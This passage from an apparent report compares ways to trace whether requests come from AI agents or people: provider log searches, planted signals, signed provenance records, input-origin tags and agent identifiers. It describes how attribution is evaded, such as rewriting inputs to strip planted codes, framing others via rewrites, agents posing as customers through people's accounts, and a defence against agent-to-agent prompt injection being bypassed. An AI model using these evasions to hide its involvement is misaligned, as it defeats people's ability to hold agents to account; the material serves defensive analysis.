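Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is unavoidable for any single post by an agent. A person could have privately instructed the agent to write anything it might write on its own, so an observer who sees only the text, its timing and other users' reactions can't establish which happened. The argument shows that both explanations are always possible, but not that they are equally likely. The researchers accept that some evidence can shift the odds. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person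 could have written instructions, it probably acted alone, but a slow response is compatible with either explanation.

### Searching a provider's logs

A provider can also compare a request with a database of its model's past outputs, a method the European Commission study calls logging. Logging needs no watermark, so an attacker can't defeat it by learning which words a watermark key favours.

Matching a request against logs still depends on the content of the text. A thorough rewrite can lower the similarity below the matching threshold, and short requests such as "summarise this email" will match many stored texts by coincidence. The logs cover only one provider and can't include text from models that people run on their own computers. Someone can also create a false match by having the model rewrite another person's text, as the teacher does in the framing attack described earlier.

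Storing all outputs greatly reduces users' privacy because the provider has to keep private conversations. According to the Commission's study, it would also prevent users from exercising their right under EU data protection law to have their data erased. Letting outsiders search the database raises further questions about where the data is stored, and sharing the whole database would be even harder. Storing short fingerprints instead of full texts would reveal less, but according to the study, identifiable features are difficult to extract from text.

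Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a narrower search that doesn't rely on what the agent wrote:

1. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent is about to read.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
3. The provider searches its logs for that signal within a short period and finds the account that sent it to the model.

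An operator who expects this can remove the code by having another program rewrite everything the agent reads. For such cases, the researchers use signals that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Codes worked almost perfectly when the operator didn't try to evade them, and the researchers report that the other signals withstood adaptive rewriting.

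The method identifies the account behind an agent, whereas a watermark shows at best which model wrote the text. It works only if the model is hosted by a company that keeps logs and the investigator can get the agent to read something. A service can't use it on a single request that has already arrived, but it could put a signal in its reply if the exchange continues. A service that only wants to know whether a request was relayed also doesn't need to identify the account. Chocron and colleagues propose limiting searches to authorised parties, recording each search, and having the provider review a match before acting on it.

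### Signed records of where a request came from

A program can attach a digitally signed record to the text it sends, for example under the industry standard C2PA. OpenAI considered this approach in 2024 because a valid signature would rule out false positives.

However, a person can remove the record by copying the text and pasting it elsewhere. According to the Commission's study, signed records are practical for documents in formats such as PDF, but not for the stream of short messages in a chat. The signature also identifies the program that produced or sent the text, which isn't always where the words came from. If someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a web form, the browser's signature could accurately show that the browser sent the request on a person's behalf.

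*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes tracking where each input came from within the agent's own system. Every input gets a tag that names the channel it came through, the person or program responsible, and the device. When the agent combines several inputs, the result inherits all of their tags. For example, if an agent summarises a stranger's email at its owner's request, the summary carries the tags of both the email and the request, and the system can refuse to treat it as an instruction from the owner alone. The paper proves that the method works under stated conditions but reports no measurements from a deployed system.

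Simpler labels have had some success in experiments. In *Prompt Infection*, tagging each message from another agent and adding a special symbol to separate it from user text stopped every attack. The symbol alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers found a way around it, so the combination may also fail against an attacker who has studied both defences.

All such records depend on the sender's cooperation. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of GitHub projects with rules on commit messages (the notes that accompany each change to the code) forbid agents to add a note that AI was involved, while a smaller share require one. A missing record, like a missing watermark, is therefore weak evidence of human authorship. Detailed records can also compromise privacy by revealing which devices and programs a person uses and whom they correspond with.

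### Identifying the agent

A service could require every agent to present an identifier, much as a website requires a login. The identifier would show who is responsible for a request, even one only five words long. Moltbook does nearly this by verifying agents through an account on the social network X. All the profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had data on an owner.

An identifier doesn't show whether the owner chose a particular action. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about signed records, which can establish an agent's origin but not why it acts or whether it is doing what its owner intended. An agent can also use a person's account and browser, so that it looks like an ordinary customer to the service. Honest operators would register their agents, but operators who want their agents to pass for people would have a reason not to.

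Permanent identifiers would let services track the same agent, and indirectly its owner, from site to site. Chocron and colleagues designed their log search to identify an account only after someone reports harm, partly to avoid such continuous tracking.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main gaps | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | one provider's model probably chose much of the wording | short, edited or forged text; other models | low if a provider checks requests it already receives |
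| Provider logs | the model produced similar text, or an account's agent read a planted signal | other providers; self-hosted models; rewriting | high, because the provider stores conversations |
| Signed record | which program produced or sent the text | copying and pasting; unsigned text | can reveal devices, programs and contacts |
| Agent identifier | which agent or owner is answerable | agents using people's accounts; private instructions | can link activity across services |

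A watermark is best suited to a provider that wants to estimate how much of its own model's text comes back in long requests. The provider already has the key and the requests, and it can tolerate individual errors as long as few people edit or forge the text. Origin tags or a targeted log search would be better for tracing a copied instruction, because they work even if a person wrote it. None of the four methods can count human decisions, because a person can delegate the wording, the sending or the choice itself without leaving a record of which they delegated.
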